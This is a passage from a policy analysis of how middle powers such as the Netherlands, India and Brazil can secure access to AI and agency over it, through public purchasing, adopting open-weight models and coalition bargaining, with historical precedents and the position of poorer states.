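Brookings would concentrate this effort on physical AI, meaning AI in robots, machines and infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched. China is already strong there, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends focusing on railways, hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about which country's law governs the operator than about the price.

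Public purchasing is the strongest part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's AI gigafactories is 0.5% of that. An order from a railway also gives the supplier operating data, which a grant does not. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign bidders but have security exceptions, which Brookings wants governments to use boldly.

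Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet, a product and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association. Korea's telephone exchanges support the argument that committed buyers help, but in Brazil captive buyers also let computer producers keep prices high. Part of the difference was whether customers could reject products that did not work, so a purchasing pact would need performance tests and a right to refuse. The assumption that security will outweigh cost is harder to judge. Europe did fund its own satellite navigation for security reasons, but the system took well over a decade. Japan's Noetra programme, which Brookings wants to build on, does not expect its robotics model until around 2030.

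### Adoption or ownership

Other writers think the debate gives too much attention to who owns the models. The Foundation for American Innovation says middle powers stand out because they have functioning economies and bureaucracies, and so "something to transform". The researcher Guy Ward-Jackson, quoted in the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers' Global Standing*, calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" because the models would fall behind within months. The institute also published a Ukrainian official's account of building a national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, on the reasoning that sovereignty means owning the layer that adapts the model. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* similarly advises countries to find the part of the industry where they can excel.

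Korea's early licences support this view, since firms far behind the seller gained most from buying foreign technology. Japan and Korea also usually did research alongside the technology they bought, which supports the same view and means that adopting AI must involve more than subscriptions.

The weaker premise is that good models will remain available. Ukraine owns its adaptation and can keep its copy of Gemma, but Google decides whether to release another model. We cannot tell from history how long companies will keep giving away something that costs them so much, because no earlier industry did it on this scale. The adoption argument works best in the two scenarios with a small premium, so a government that follows it should track the premium by testing open and closed models on its own tasks every few months.

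### The Netherlands, India and Brazil

The five questions about agency give very different answers for three countries that all count as middle powers.

| Question | Netherlands | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it get the technology? | Yes, on much the same terms as other American allies | Yes; a public pool of 38,000 American chips in early 2026 | Models, yes; advanced chips have needed an American licence since November 2026, with exemptions for qualifying American-owned buyers |
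| Can it keep it running? | Partly, with open-weight models on Dutch and shared European machines | For many tasks, with its own models and chips already installed | Partly, with open-weight models, but much depends on who owns the data centre |
| Can it switch? | Yes for most uses; EU law also eases changes of cloud supplier | Yes; suppliers compete for a huge market | Yes for models, much less for hardware |
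| Can it regulate use at home? | Strongly, through the EU, though not alone | Yes, but so far mostly with guidelines | Yes; the Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 |
| Can it influence suppliers? | Yes, through ASML, but slowly and at great risk | Somewhat, through its market and engineers | A little, through electricity, land and its market |

The Netherlands has the strongest leverage because American chip factories depend on ASML's lithography machines, but that leverage works too slowly to help if American models suddenly become unavailable. It is more useful in long negotiations over who may buy chips or be listed as a trusted partner. In an emergency, a hospital in Utrecht would depend on other preparations.

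India is weaker at the bottom of the supply chain and stronger further up. It relies on American chips, but its engineers can train a model for Indian languages and run it without anyone's permission. It also has diplomatic weight that smaller buyers lack. In 2008, for example, nuclear suppliers exempted it from their own rule. But India may be giving up some of its freedom on the fourth question to improve its position on the first, since the Atlantic Council describes its AI partnership with Washington as focused partly on "pro-innovation regulation".

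Brazil's position changed most in 2026, because of the November rule on chip exports. Brazil has land and electricity that data-centre companies want. In September 2025 its government offered them tax relief if they reserved at least a tenth of their capacity for the domestic market. The offer was a provisional measure that needed Congress's approval to last. A tenth of a 100-megawatt site's capacity would power about 5,000 chips. But capacity sold to Brazilian customers still belongs to the company, and under the American rule that company will often be American.

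The answers also depend on the use. All three countries have nearly full agency in drafting tax office letters, because several free models are good enough and the work can wait a day. In designing drugs or machines, Dutch firms have the data and the money but compete with American firms that may have better models. To find new software flaws, all three countries depend on what American companies and officials decide to share. A single score would hide that Brazil's tax office is better placed than the Dutch power grid.

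After the June order, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* a coalition that would combine such unequal positions. The newsletter writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, summarises it as pooling Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise to bargain for access. The list does not include India or Brazil. Washington could split off the coalition's members one at a time, as it could with Leicht's $500 billion project.

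### States with little to bargain with

Most of this advice assumes that a country has something to offer. Many states have no chokepoint, no large market and few engineers, and only about a third of people in the least developed countries use the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's claim that these countries lack the institutions AI could transform is too gloomy as a general rule. An American company has delivered blood to Rwanda's hospitals by drone since 2016 because the government could organise one service well. Still, a ministry needs reliable electricity and a few trained people before the choice of AI model matters.

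Poorer states can gain from rivalry between suppliers. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China is spreading cheap, near-frontier open-weight models and is well placed to become the default supplier of infrastructure for AI in machines, especially in the aspiring manufacturing centres of the global South. The Atlantic Council reports that Washington has responded with finance through the World Bank and its own export and development banks, and with a technology corps within the Peace Corps, its overseas volunteer service. A government that can accept help from both will get better terms than one that must choose, so an American demand for exclusivity would hurt these states most.

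Earlier cases are mixed on whether gains for middle powers also reach poorer countries. When oil producers raised prices in 1973, poor countries without oil had to pay more too, and later aid from the producers covered only part of the cost. Airbus, by contrast, gave every airline a second seller. India is the best precedent. It stopped granting patents on medicines themselves in the 1970s, and its firms became skilled at making cheap copies. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered aid groups a year's HIV treatment for about $350 per patient, when the original drugs cost $10,000 or more in rich countries.

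India's drug makers could sell to anyone, but a government with guaranteed access to a model cannot transfer that access to a neighbour. Such guarantees can also leave others worse off during a shortage. Suppose a provider normally gives 60 units of computing time to customers at home, 25 to allies and 15 to everyone else, and a shortage removes 12 units. If all three groups lose the same proportion, everyone else gets 13.2 units. If home customers and allies are guaranteed their full amounts, everyone else gets 3.

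Middle powers that want their gains to spread would need to spend some of their money on things others can copy, such as open models adapted to local needs, published safety tests and recordings of neglected languages. A Swahili speech collection paid for by Kenya would also serve Tanzania, and Hausa recordings from Nigeria would be useful in Niger, which has far less to spend on them.
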